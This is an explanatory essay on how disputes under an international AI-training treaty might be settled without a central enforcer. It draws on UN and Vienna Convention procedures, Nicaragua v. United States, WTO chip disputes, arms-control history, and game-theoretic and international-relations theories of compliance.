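# How disputes under an international AI agreement would be settled without a central enforcer

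## Treaties without an enforcer

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would be a treaty, a set of written promises between states. Researchers and campaigners have drafted such treaties, which would, for example, restrict the training of the most powerful systems. All of them face an old problem in international law, the lack of a central enforcer. A court inside a country can call on the police, but no international body has both the authority and the force to make any state obey a ruling, least of all a state as strong as the United States or China. Governments have still signed thousands of treaties and developed ways to handle disputes over them. How well these would work for an AI treaty depends partly on its text and partly on what each party can do to the others if talks fail.

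Suppose a treaty forbids any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. A training run is the process, lasting weeks or months, in which a developer passes data through thousands of chips to produce an AI model. State A's satellites show a data centre in state B giving off far more heat than its declared work would produce. An informant also tells A's intelligence service that the chips there are training a prohibited model, which B denies.

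A and B may disagree about what the text means. B might admit to four runs, each below the limit, whose results it later merged into one model, and argue that the treaty limits runs but doesn't mention merging. Or they may disagree about what happened. B might say that the chips are forecasting the weather, and A's national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence) cannot show what a chip is computing. Or they may agree on both points but disagree about the consequences of a breach, such as whether B must delete the model or only stop, and whether A may start its own run in the meantime. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, lists similar categories of legal disputes that a state may agree in advance to submit to the court: the interpretation of a treaty, the existence of a fact that would amount to a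 breach, and the reparation owed for a breach.

These questions call for different kinds of help. Lawyers can interpret a clause from its wording and history, but finding out what ran on B's chips requires access to the building or the computer logs. An accused government can also switch between the questions, first denying the run, then arguing that the treaty allows it, then calling the breach too small to matter.

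### From consultation to force

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter obliges the parties to any dispute that could endanger peace to first seek a peaceful solution by negotiation, enquiry, mediation, arbitration, a court or other means "of their own choice". Consultation is the mildest of these. One party asks another for an explanation, either through diplomats or in a consultative commission, which is a standing and usually confidential meeting of the parties to a treaty. Both parties have to attend for consultation to take place, and many treaties require them to, though no treaty can make them agree.

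An inspection can settle the question of fact, but it takes place on B's soil and so needs B's consent. B may have consented years earlier by signing a treaty that allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site where another party suspects a breach. B can still physically turn the inspectors away. If it does, A knows that B has broken its duty to admit them, but still does not know what was on the chips. Mediation, in which a third state or an official carries proposals between the two, requires both sides to consent first to the mediator and then to the terms.

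A court or a panel of arbitrators can give a binding ruling, but only if both states have consented. Under its Statute, the International Court of Justice can hear a case if the parties refer it jointly, if a treaty between them provides for it, or if both have made general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. A state that consented in advance can therefore face a case even if it now objects. If it does not appear, the court may still rule, but must first satisfy itself that the claim is sound in fact and law.

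Any UN member may bring a dispute to the Security Council, so A can do so without B's consent. Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, the Council can recommend terms of settlement, and a state that is party to the dispute must abstain from the vote. Under Chapter VII, the Council can find a threat to the peace and order economic sanctions or military action, and Article 25 requires every UN member to carry out its decisions. Such an order needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it, even if that member is a party to the dispute. B can therefore expect no order against it if it is a permanent member or has a reliable ally among them. An AI treaty would matter most between the United States and China, which both have a veto.

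A can also stop performing its own side of the bargain. The rules for this are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose text the FCDO (1980), Britain's foreign ministry, publishes in its treaty series. Article 60 allows suspension only after a "material breach", meaning a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If A and B are the only parties, B's material breach entitles A to invoke it as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty, in whole or in part. With more parties there are several routes:

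- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either with B alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and B.
- Any party may suspend its own duties if the treaty is of such a kind that one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party".

A limit on AI training would probably fit the last description, since one forbidden system could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. But then a single breach would give every other party grounds to resume training, which may be what A joined the treaty to prevent.

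A decides for itself whether there has been a breach, without a judge confirming it first, but a tribunal may later find that A was the party in the wrong. Article 65 requires A to give written notice of what it intends to do and why, and to wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If B objects, the two must return to the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, and after twelve months without a solution either may ask the UN Secretary-General to start a conciliation. An AI treaty would need shorter deadlines, because a training run could finish before the notice period ends. Article 60 allows this, since it does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their settled practice.

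Sanctions don't require B's consent. A can cut off chips, credit or trade on its own, but this will have little effect on B if other suppliers step in, and A may have promised in a trade treaty not to do it. Sanctions ordered by the UN Security Council bind every UN member, but any permanent member of the Council can veto them. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to get around the veto with a "snapback" clause.

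A's last option is force, where the gap between what A can do and what it may lawfully do is widest. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. The Council may authorise force, but without that authorisation A has to rely on Article 51. This preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and requires A to report to the Council immediately. A training run is not an armed attack under that wording, however dangerous the finished model might be. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but A would have to stretch even that claim a long way to cover bombing a data centre. A also could not lawfully use or threaten force to make B sign the treaty in the first place. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a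 state procured it by using or threatening force in violation of the Charter's principles.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice over the mining of its harbours and American support for the contras, the rebels fighting its government. *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court's overview of the case, describes the proceedings. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction. The court rejected this argument that November, relying on a general declaration the United States had made in 1946, and in January 1985 the United States announced that it would no longer take part. On 27 June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and that it must stop and pay reparation.

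The judges had to establish secret facts without help from the state that knew them, and A would be in a similar position. The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a communiqué from the day of the judgment, describes their method. They used press reports only to corroborate other evidence, gave particular weight to high officials' admissions against their own state's interest, and drew on a State Department publication that nobody had formally submitted. They chose not to order their own enquiry, though they could have. On this basis they found that the US President had authorised a government agency to lay the mines, and they rejected the American plea of collective self-defence by twelve votes to three. A court can evidently establish a great deal without a defendant's cooperation when the operation has left wreckage, witnesses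 and public admissions, but a training run inside a closed building might leave none of these.

The communiqué also shows how a state can limit its consent to the court's jurisdiction in advance. The American declaration of 1946 excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless every party affected by the decision was also before the court. El Salvador was affected but absent, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter as a treaty. They relied instead on customary law, which also forbids the use of force, and on a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. No customary rule prohibits large training runs, so a similar reservation could leave the court unable to rule on disputes under a multilateral AI treaty at all.

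The Security Council did not enforce the judgment. Article 94 of the Charter lets the winner of a case ask the Council to give effect to the judgment, and Nicaragua's ambassador did so in October 1986 (Astorga, 1986, *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*). According to the United Nations record of the meeting of 22 October, the American representative replied that nothing in the Charter could create consent to jurisdiction where none existed. He also reminded members that four days earlier President Reagan had signed a law authorising new aid to the rebels. Eleven members voted for a draft resolution calling for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment and three abstained, as the United Nations table of that year's meetings records, but the United States vetoed it. The duty to abstain in one's own dispute did not help Nicaragua, because the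 Charter's wording applies it to decisions under Chapter VI, and Article 94 is in a different chapter.

Nicaragua returned to the court in 1988 to claim reparation, but the United States still refused to appear. In September 1991, before the court had fixed any sum, Nicaragua dropped the case. *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (2017) reports that Nicaragua's letter cited agreements with the United States on Nicaragua's economic, commercial and technical development. The United States never paid the claim, but the judgment did settle what the law required and what had happened. The unpaid claim may also have been useful to Nicaragua as a concession it could offer, though the letter does not show how much it was worth.

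### The World Trade Organization and the chip dispute

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a court-like system that is harder for an unwilling government to avoid. A member with a complaint first asks for consultations. If they fail, it can ask for a panel to hear the case, and the respondent can block only the first request. Third World Network reported in June 2026 that India had blocked China's first request in May, in a dispute over India's tariffs and solar subsidies, and that the panel went ahead on China's second request.

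Enforcement after the ruling is weak, because a losing government that keeps the offending measure faces no fine. The winner may ask for permission to withdraw trade concessions of equal value, which usually means raising tariffs on the loser's goods. This is a serious threat when it comes from a large importer, but a small country that raises tariffs may hurt itself more than its opponent.

Since December 2019, a losing party has also been able to stop the process before it gets that far. The United States had for years blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, until it had too few members to hear cases. The last member's term ended in 2020, and the body still cannot hear a case, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Because a panel report is not binding while an appeal is pending, a party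 can now put a ruling on hold indefinitely by appealing it. The United States did this after a panel reported in January 2026 on its clean-energy tax credits, as LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* describes. Governments still file complaints, with thirteen new ones in 2025 compared with ten the year before by MLex's count, so they seem to get something out of the procedure even without a final ruling.

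One complaint concerns the hardware AI depends on. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, including some goods made abroad with American technology. On 12 December China requested consultations at the WTO, in case DS615. According to Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, China argues that the controls break the rule that a member must treat all others alike and the ban on quantitative limits on exports. China also argues that they are a disguised restriction on trade, which the treaty's national security exception cannot justify. Jaffe finds the question "a surprisingly close call", partly because no WTO ruling has settled how the exception applies to export controls.

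The United States argues that the WTO should not rule on national security claims. A spokesman for the US Trade Representative said this in December 2022, according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. The following month, the United States told other members that it had been "a mistake" to begin judging national security at the WTO at all, as the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) recounts. This position conflicts with WTO case law. In 2019, a panel hearing Ukraine's complaint about Russian transit restrictions held that it could review such claims, according to METI, Japan's trade ministry.

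Nearly four years on, DS615 is still in consultations. China has revised its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but Jaffe found in 2026 that the dispute had not gone to a panel. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, the American government's page on the case, lists it as pending and has no entry later than February 2023. The United States could not have blocked a panel for long, so China appears to have chosen not to press for one. Its reasons are not public. If China won, the United States could file an appeal that nobody can hear, and Jaffe adds that a ruling for either side would probably drive at least one of the world's two largest economies further from the WTO.

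### The test-ban treaty's dispute article

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear test explosions, creates no court of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI* explains how the treaty handles disputes. Parties that disagree about the treaty's application or interpretation must consult each other. The Executive Council, a body of the treaty's organisation, may offer to act as a go-between, urge the parties to choose a procedure and recommend a time limit for it. The case can go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. The organisation cannot be a party there, but it can ask the court for a non-binding advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly approves. The treaty gives neither the Council nor the conference of all parties the power to impose a settlement.

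The negotiators separated the different kinds of dispute. Article IV covers suspicions about a state's conduct, through requests for clarification and on-site inspections, and Article V covers measures to remedy a breach. The closing paragraph of Article VI leaves both articles unaffected, so a state under suspicion cannot delay an inspection by opening a dispute about the treaty's wording. An AI treaty with the same provision would let state A press for an inspection of state B's data centre while the two were still disputing what counts as a training run.

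## The realist argument and its rivals

Suppose inspectors get into state B's data centre and find the forbidden model. State A then has its proof, but none of the procedures described so far can make B delete the model if B is strong enough to refuse. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much this matters. Realists explain what states do by their power and need for security, and expect a treaty to hold only as long as it suits its strongest parties. Institutionalists accept that states are selfish but think rules and monitoring can make it in their interest to keep a promise. On the managerial view, most governments intend to comply, and when they fall short, it is usually because the text is unclear or they lack the means.

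### Covenants without the sword

Realists often trace their argument to Thomas Hobbes. In the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) explained why individuals need a sovereign, writing that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". People deal fairly with each other only when they want to and can do so safely, so they need a power that frightens all of them into it. States have no such power above them, and in an earlier chapter Hobbes drew the legal conclusion that "Where there is no common power, there is no law". He thought kingdoms therefore expand and weaken their neighbours for fear of invasion. But he did not ask for a world sovereign, and his remark about safety allows for states keeping promises when it is safe and useful to do so.

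The political scientist John Mearsheimer gave the argument its best-known modern form. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions:

- States have no authority above them.
- Every state has some ability to attack others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- Survival is a state's most basic motive.
- States think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate.

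None of these makes any state aggressive. Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear each other, rely on themselves and seek as much power relative to others as they can get. Some realists reject the last step and think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power.

Mearsheimer sees two obstacles to cooperation. One is the fear of cheating, which is greatest with weapons because a cheater may gain enough of an advantage to defeat its victim before the victim can respond. The other is concern about relative gains. Suppose a treaty saves A $3 billion a year and B $6 billion. Both gain, but B gains $3 billion a year more, which it could spend on forces to use against A. A might refuse such a treaty even if B could not cheat. A cap on AI training would raise this problem immediately, since it would either preserve the leader's advantage or give the follower time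 to catch up.

Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sign treaties. He cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and eased both sides' fears of cheating, but he denies that the treaties had much effect by themselves. On this view, an AI treaty would last only as long as the United States and China could each match or punish the other's breach.

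If a state kept to a burdensome limit after becoming strong enough to ignore it safely, that would be evidence against realism. But a realist can always say afterwards that compliance must have served the state's interests, so the test only works if someone states those interests in advance. Mearsheimer did make a prediction about NATO, writing that realists expected it either to disappear or to reconstitute itself around the new balance of power in Europe. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that his earlier forecasts of decline for NATO and the European Community had already failed. NATO has since grown from sixteen members to thirty-two, which counts against the prediction that it would disappear, though a realist could describe the growth as a reconstitution against Russia.

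Ruggie (1995) objects on historical grounds that American policymakers after 1945 had institutional aims as well as strategic ones. These aims shaped their policy towards the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and realists of the time consistently opposed them. Mearsheimer can explain this too, because he expects the most powerful states to design institutions that preserve their power. The dispute is hard to settle with cases in which the strongest state both wrote the rules and benefited from them.

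### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later headed the American arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), when the proposed nuclear test ban had made detection the main subject of debate. A government thinking of cheating, he wrote, will ask whether it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001) quotes the article at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

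Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought that economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on reckless ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect other policies it cared about more. He also doubted that they would work without military measures. Restorative military measures would return the injured country to the position it would have held without a treaty, for instance by letting it resume its own tests. But Iklé argued that the cheater then risks very little, since it gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. Punitive measures, such as a lasting military build-up, would leave the cheater worse off than it would have been without a treaty. They would also cost the injured country money and make the arms race more dangerous, and they deter only if the cheater believes in advance that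 the injured country will take them despite these drawbacks.

Under an AI treaty, A's restorative measure would be to resume its own training. Like suspending the treaty, this could defeat A's purpose in joining.

Roberts reviewed how far Iklé's pessimism still held forty years later. By then the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, and many treaties had gained inspectors, permanent bodies to hear complaints and some penalties. But Roberts also found problems that Iklé had not foreseen. When a treaty has many parties, a breach may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states, for example, took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. Allies had also become suspicious of American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical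 and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts also suspects that some governments would rather argue about evidence than act on it.

A forbidden AI system might threaten every party, which would make a coalition easier to assemble. Proving the violation would probably be harder, since the accusing state would have to convince other governments of what had happened inside a chip.

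Sceptics of arms control still cite Iklé. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute that argues against most such agreements, complains that Washington seldom acts on breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) goes further, arguing that meaningful limits are impossible between the United States, which wants stability, and rivals who want to overturn the existing order. The historical evidence comes from *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2018), which examines Germany's breaches of the Versailles treaty, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the weapons programmes of Iraq and North Korea. The institute chose cases in which nobody now disputes the violation, so they can show how governments respond to a breach but not how often governments keep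 their treaties.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, accepted most of the realists' premises. In *After Hegemony* (1984) he set out to show that selfish states with no government above them could still form lasting arrangements. Much of the work that followed uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If they play only once, each is better off cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat.

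States usually deal with each other many times, which changes the calculation. Suppose that in each round a state gets T = 5 by cheating a partner that is still cooperating, R = 3 when both cooperate, and P = 1 after cooperation has collapsed. A payoff in the next round is worth δ (delta) times the same payoff now, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for a patient government that expects the relationship to last.

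Now suppose that B cheats, that A finds out and responds only after k rounds, and that neither cooperates again. B receives 5 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in every round after that. Had it stayed honest, it would have received 3 in every round. Adding up both streams, with later rounds discounted by δ, gives:

- Staying honest: 3 / (1 − δ)
- Cheating: [5(1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k] / (1 − δ)

B does at least as well by staying honest if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, which rearranges to:

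δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

When this holds for both sides, the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. The middle column below shows how patient B must be if the treaty collapses after the breach. Collapse is a restorative response in Iklé's sense, and it deters B only because B values the treaty well above having none. The last column assumes that A also punishes B, which reduces B's payoff to −3 instead of 1.

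| Rounds before A responds (k) | δ needed if the treaty collapses | δ needed if A also punishes B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Quick detection and severe punishment can therefore each make up for impatience. In the model, even slow detection can deter cheating. If a round is one month and δ is 0.99, A could take more than five years to catch B and B would still not gain from cheating.

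Before criticising the institutionalists, Mearsheimer lists four things they say rules can do. Rules can increase the number of dealings between the same states, so that a cheater has more to lose, and link different issues, so that a state that cheats on arms loses something in trade. They can also provide information that exposes cheating early, and make each new agreement easier to negotiate and monitor. Cheating can also damage a state's reputation, so that states outside the broken treaty may refuse to deal with it too. According to Dai, scholars based their account of institutions on the supply of information but made little effort to specify how institutions supply it. How they do so differs between treaties, and for an AI treaty it would largely determine k.

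The formula gives B a payoff of only 1 after discovery because A can still hurt it. Suppose instead that B finishes the forbidden system before A responds, and that the system gives B an advantage A can never undo. If that advantage is worth 5 in every later round, B is choosing between 5 forever and 3 forever, and no value of δ would keep it honest. If the advantage is worth more than 5, patience makes the problem worse, because a patient government puts more weight on the years in which it would enjoy the advantage.

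Cheating can be worthwhile for B even if it isn't certain to win. If q is its chance of finishing in time and W is the value of the prize in each later round, a very patient B compares 3 with qW + (1 − q) × 1, because the first few rounds hardly matter to it. Cheating is better if q is above 0.5 when W is 5, or above 0.1 when W is 21.

Mearsheimer makes the same point without the algebra, borrowing the phrase "swift, decisive defection" from the political scientist Charles Lipson. A country that loses a round of trade policy can retaliate in the next, but it may not survive losing a round of military competition. Institutionalists themselves thought their theory less useful for security than for trade. Whether AI belongs with security depends on whether the first state to build a very powerful system could stop others from catching up, which is still an open question. If rivals could match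 it within months, the game would continue and the original formula would apply.

Realists also object that the payoffs in the game leave out relative gains. Mearsheimer cites three studies of economic relations among allies, where military fears should have been weakest. Stephen Krasner found that states negotiating over international communications hardly worried about cheating but worried much more about who would gain most. Joseph Grieco found much the same in trade talks between the United States and the European Community, as did Michael Mastanduno in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Keohane admitted that he had made "a major mistake" in paying too little attention to how states divide the gains. Robert Powell, whose work Keohane cited in his own defence, argued that relative gains matter little when war is unlikely. If he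 is right, they would be less of an obstacle to an AI treaty between Britain and France than to one between the United States and China.

Findings like Krasner's count against the institutionalist account of what prevents cooperation. The evidence against it would be stronger if states known to have cheated got later agreements on the same terms as other states, or if faster and better monitoring did not make states more likely to keep their promises.

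### Unclear rules and weak governments

The managerial view owes most to the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. He had been legal adviser to the State Department and later represented Nicaragua in its case against the United States, and she had been Under Secretary of the US Air Force. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that no one can measure how well states keep their treaties overall. They treat "states generally comply" and "states cheat whenever it suits them" as rival starting assumptions that no evidence can prove, and argue that the first is more useful. Governments negotiate treaties that suit them, cannot reconsider every obligation each time it applies, and feel some pressure to obey the law.

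Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches have causes other than a decision to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money, staff or authority to carry out its promise, or results may arrive years after signature. On this view, the sensible responses are consultation, clarification and technical help, with sanctions playing a small part. They also think a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance.

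Part of this fits AI well. When B merges four permitted runs into one large model, the cause may be a gap in the text, which the parties could close with an amendment. A government may also fail to notice what a private company is training on its territory, in which case help with monitoring would achieve more than sanctions. The idea of an acceptable level of compliance is harder to apply. A fisheries treaty can survive some overfishing, but an AI agreement may not be able to tolerate any breaches if one forbidden system could do irreversible harm.

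In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but they deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. States choose which treaties to sign, and they often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore show only that a treaty demands little. Downs and colleagues focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting and so needs stronger enforcement.

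The repeated game shows why. With R still at 3, P still at 1, and A responding after one round, a treaty that forbids something almost worthless, so that T is only 3.2, requires δ ≥ 0.09, which nearly any government meets. If the treaty forbids something very valuable, so that T is 11, the condition is δ ≥ 0.8. A perfect record under the first treaty therefore gives no reason to expect compliance with the second. For example, compliance with a ban on training runs larger than anyone currently plans would probably be perfect only while nobody planned such a run.

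Realists can also accept high compliance figures. In a 1998 review of compliance theories, Simmons noted that even Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of modern realism, agreed that states obey international law fairly widely. The compliance rate therefore cannot show which school is right. Measuring how much a treaty changes what states do would be more useful, but that requires estimating what they would have done without it.

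The managerial view would be weaker if capable governments often broke clear rules that they had ample time to meet. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European treaty on air pollution, comes close to such a case. Its wording is clear, its parties had enough time, and governments with more political capacity complied no better than the rest. The argument of Downs and colleagues would be weaker if states complied for decades with a treaty that made them give up something valuable, even though nobody could punish a breach.

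### The bargaining range

The theories so far concern promises that states have already made. James Fearon, an American political scientist, instead asked why states fight when they could negotiate. War destroys lives and property, so two states that can foresee the likely result should be able to agree on something close to it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he showed that such a settlement exists under quite general conditions.

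Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and A would win a war over it with probability 0.6. War would do each side damage worth 0.1. Fighting would then give A 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average, and B 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.5. B will accept any that leaves it at least 0.3, so it can concede up to 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war, and these splits form the bargaining range.

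The range helps show how written terms and leverage fit together. Leverage is anything a party can do or withhold that would leave another party worse off for refusing, and here it is military strength. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8, and a treaty that gives A 0.55 is in danger even though its text is the same. Negotiators still have to choose a point within the range, because military strength doesn't determine one, and a written text lets both sides know which point they chose.

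Fearon gave three reasons why states might still fail to agree on a bargain within the range. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that neither knows where the range lies. The disputed thing may be hard to divide. Or they may have a commitment problem, in which both sides like a bargain but one will later have reason to break it. Powell (2006) argued that a bargaining range exists even when the disputed thing cannot be divided, and that the difficulty in such cases is also commitment.

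A rapid shift in power creates a commitment problem of this kind. Suppose B is building a system that will cut A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.2 next year. From then on, B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it would never concede more than 0.3. Suppose also that the years after the shift account for 90 per cent of what is at stake, and that whoever wins a war keeps everything permanently. Even if B handed over everything this year, peace would give A at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Fighting now would give A 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so A attacks.

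A permanent split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would have been better for both than the war, and B would gladly have promised it. But A knows that B could demand new terms next year, and no central enforcer can hold B to the old ones. Powell finds the same problem where the disputed thing is itself a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 or the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Advanced chips and the right to train large models would also be sources of power, because each concession would weaken a state's position in the next negotiation.

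Slower shifts are less dangerous. If B's system reduced A's chance only to 0.5, B would still concede up to 0.6 afterwards. Peace could then give A as much as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so A would have no reason to attack. A treaty that slowed AI development on both sides could therefore help, if A could verify it.

Higher costs of war also help keep the peace. If war costs each side 0.3 in the large-shift example, A can expect only 0.3 from fighting, while B would concede up to 0.5 even after the shift, so peace could be worth as much as 0.55 to A. This may partly explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949. A war between two nuclear powers would cost each far more than 0.3. Sabotaging a data centre would cost much less, which is why some proposals for AI rely on sabotage instead.

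The historical evidence is mixed. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than bargaining*, gives the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender in the Second World War as an example of a commitment problem, because they did not believe any deal with Hitler would be enforceable. He says the same of negotiations with Saddam Hussein over nuclear weapons before the 2003 war. But he also points out that many long conflicts, which commitment problems are supposed to explain, end in negotiated settlements. The theory would be wrong if states regularly let large, fast and foreseeable shifts in power pass peacefully when they could have fought with little loss.

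### What states put in their treaties

If treaties only recorded the balance of power, states would have little reason to write dispute clauses with care. Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, tested whether they do, using a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only about half contained any provision for resolving disputes. These provisions were more common where cooperation was harder, for example where the parties had a strong incentive to cheat, were uncertain about each other, or would later be tempted to abandon the agreement.

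Dispute clauses closely follow the difficulty of the problem, which is evidence against the idea that they are decoration. If they had appeared at random, or mostly where nobody had any reason to cheat, that would have supported the realists. The pattern is weaker evidence that the clauses work, because Koremenos coded what governments wrote, and a government can draft a sensible clause and then ignore it.

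States also have reasons to leave out a dispute clause. Guzman notes in *The Cost of Credibility* that mandatory dispute clauses are the exception. Such a clause makes compliance more likely by making a breach more damaging to the violator. But if a breach happens anyway, the clause leaves the parties jointly worse off, because the violator's loss of reputation does not bring its victim an equal gain. Governments therefore have to weigh a more credible promise against a larger joint loss if it is broken.

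Others may respond to a breach even if the agreement has no enforcement terms. Koremenos (2011) argues that such an agreement can still matter, and refers to human rights treaties that prompted enforcement from outside the agreement. She adds that some provisions are missing because the situation does not call for them. An AI treaty without penalties might still lead to export controls if a party broke it.

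In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is a more basic obstacle and the main reason arms control deals have historically been very rare. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal that leaves them equally safe for less money. But a state will disarm only if it can see enough of its rival's weapons to be sure of compliance, and what it sees may also show it where the rival is weak and how to attack. Sometimes any inspection close enough to reassure one side would be unsafe for the other.

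Coe and Vaynman set out this trade-off in a formal model and then examined three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, competition between the great powers in the years between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. Only one side can arm in the basic model, which suits Iraq better than the Cold War, but in an online appendix they let both sides arm and find that the main results still hold. Three cases, even very large ones, cannot establish how often the trade-off is decisive. It would count against the theory if rivals that could monitor each other safely still refused to limit their arms, or if states regularly accepted inspections that exposed them to attack.

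Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, recognises that it is difficult to prove compliance without helping foreign spies, but thinks the question of why adversaries negotiate at all comes first. A safe method of inspection will not produce a treaty if one government sees no benefit in talking.

The monitoring problem could be severe for AI. Inspectors who learned enough about B's data centre to identify a training run might also learn how B designs its models, which military work it runs on the same chips, and where a strike on the power supply or cooling would do the most damage. B could therefore have good reason to turn inspectors away even if it had trained nothing forbidden.

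## Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow

In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union avoided much of this inspection problem by limiting things that each could count from outside. Satellites could see a missile silo far more easily than the missile inside it, so around 1966 American planners turned from limits on missiles to limits on launchers. Sidney Graybeal, an American negotiator, explained this to senators at a closed hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for such missiles.

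Neither Washington nor Moscow could force the other to keep their nuclear treaties without unacceptable harm to itself. Each could have destroyed the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither would have gone to war over an extra missile silo. Their treaties are therefore the closest precedent for a dispute between the United States and China over AI training, although silos are much easier to see than training runs.

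### Three commissions without a judge

The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with complaints. Under its founding *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, with as many staff as it wanted. The first Soviet commissioner was a general. The first American commissioner, Graybeal, had spent fourteen years at the CIA, and his delegation always included a senior intelligence officer. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

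The two sides could raise suspected breaches, "situations which may be considered ambiguous" and accidental interference with each other's satellites. They also worked out how to dismantle surplus weapons and could discuss amendments. Each side decided for itself what information to provide.

The commission had no neutral member and no tie-breaking vote. The commissioners took turns in the chair and followed instructions from their capitals, and the US president decided which complaints Washington would raise. The commission could therefore record only what both governments already accepted. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it also could not impose sanctions. To rule on disputes, it would have needed a member whose vote could decide a case against either superpower, and neither government would have agreed to that.

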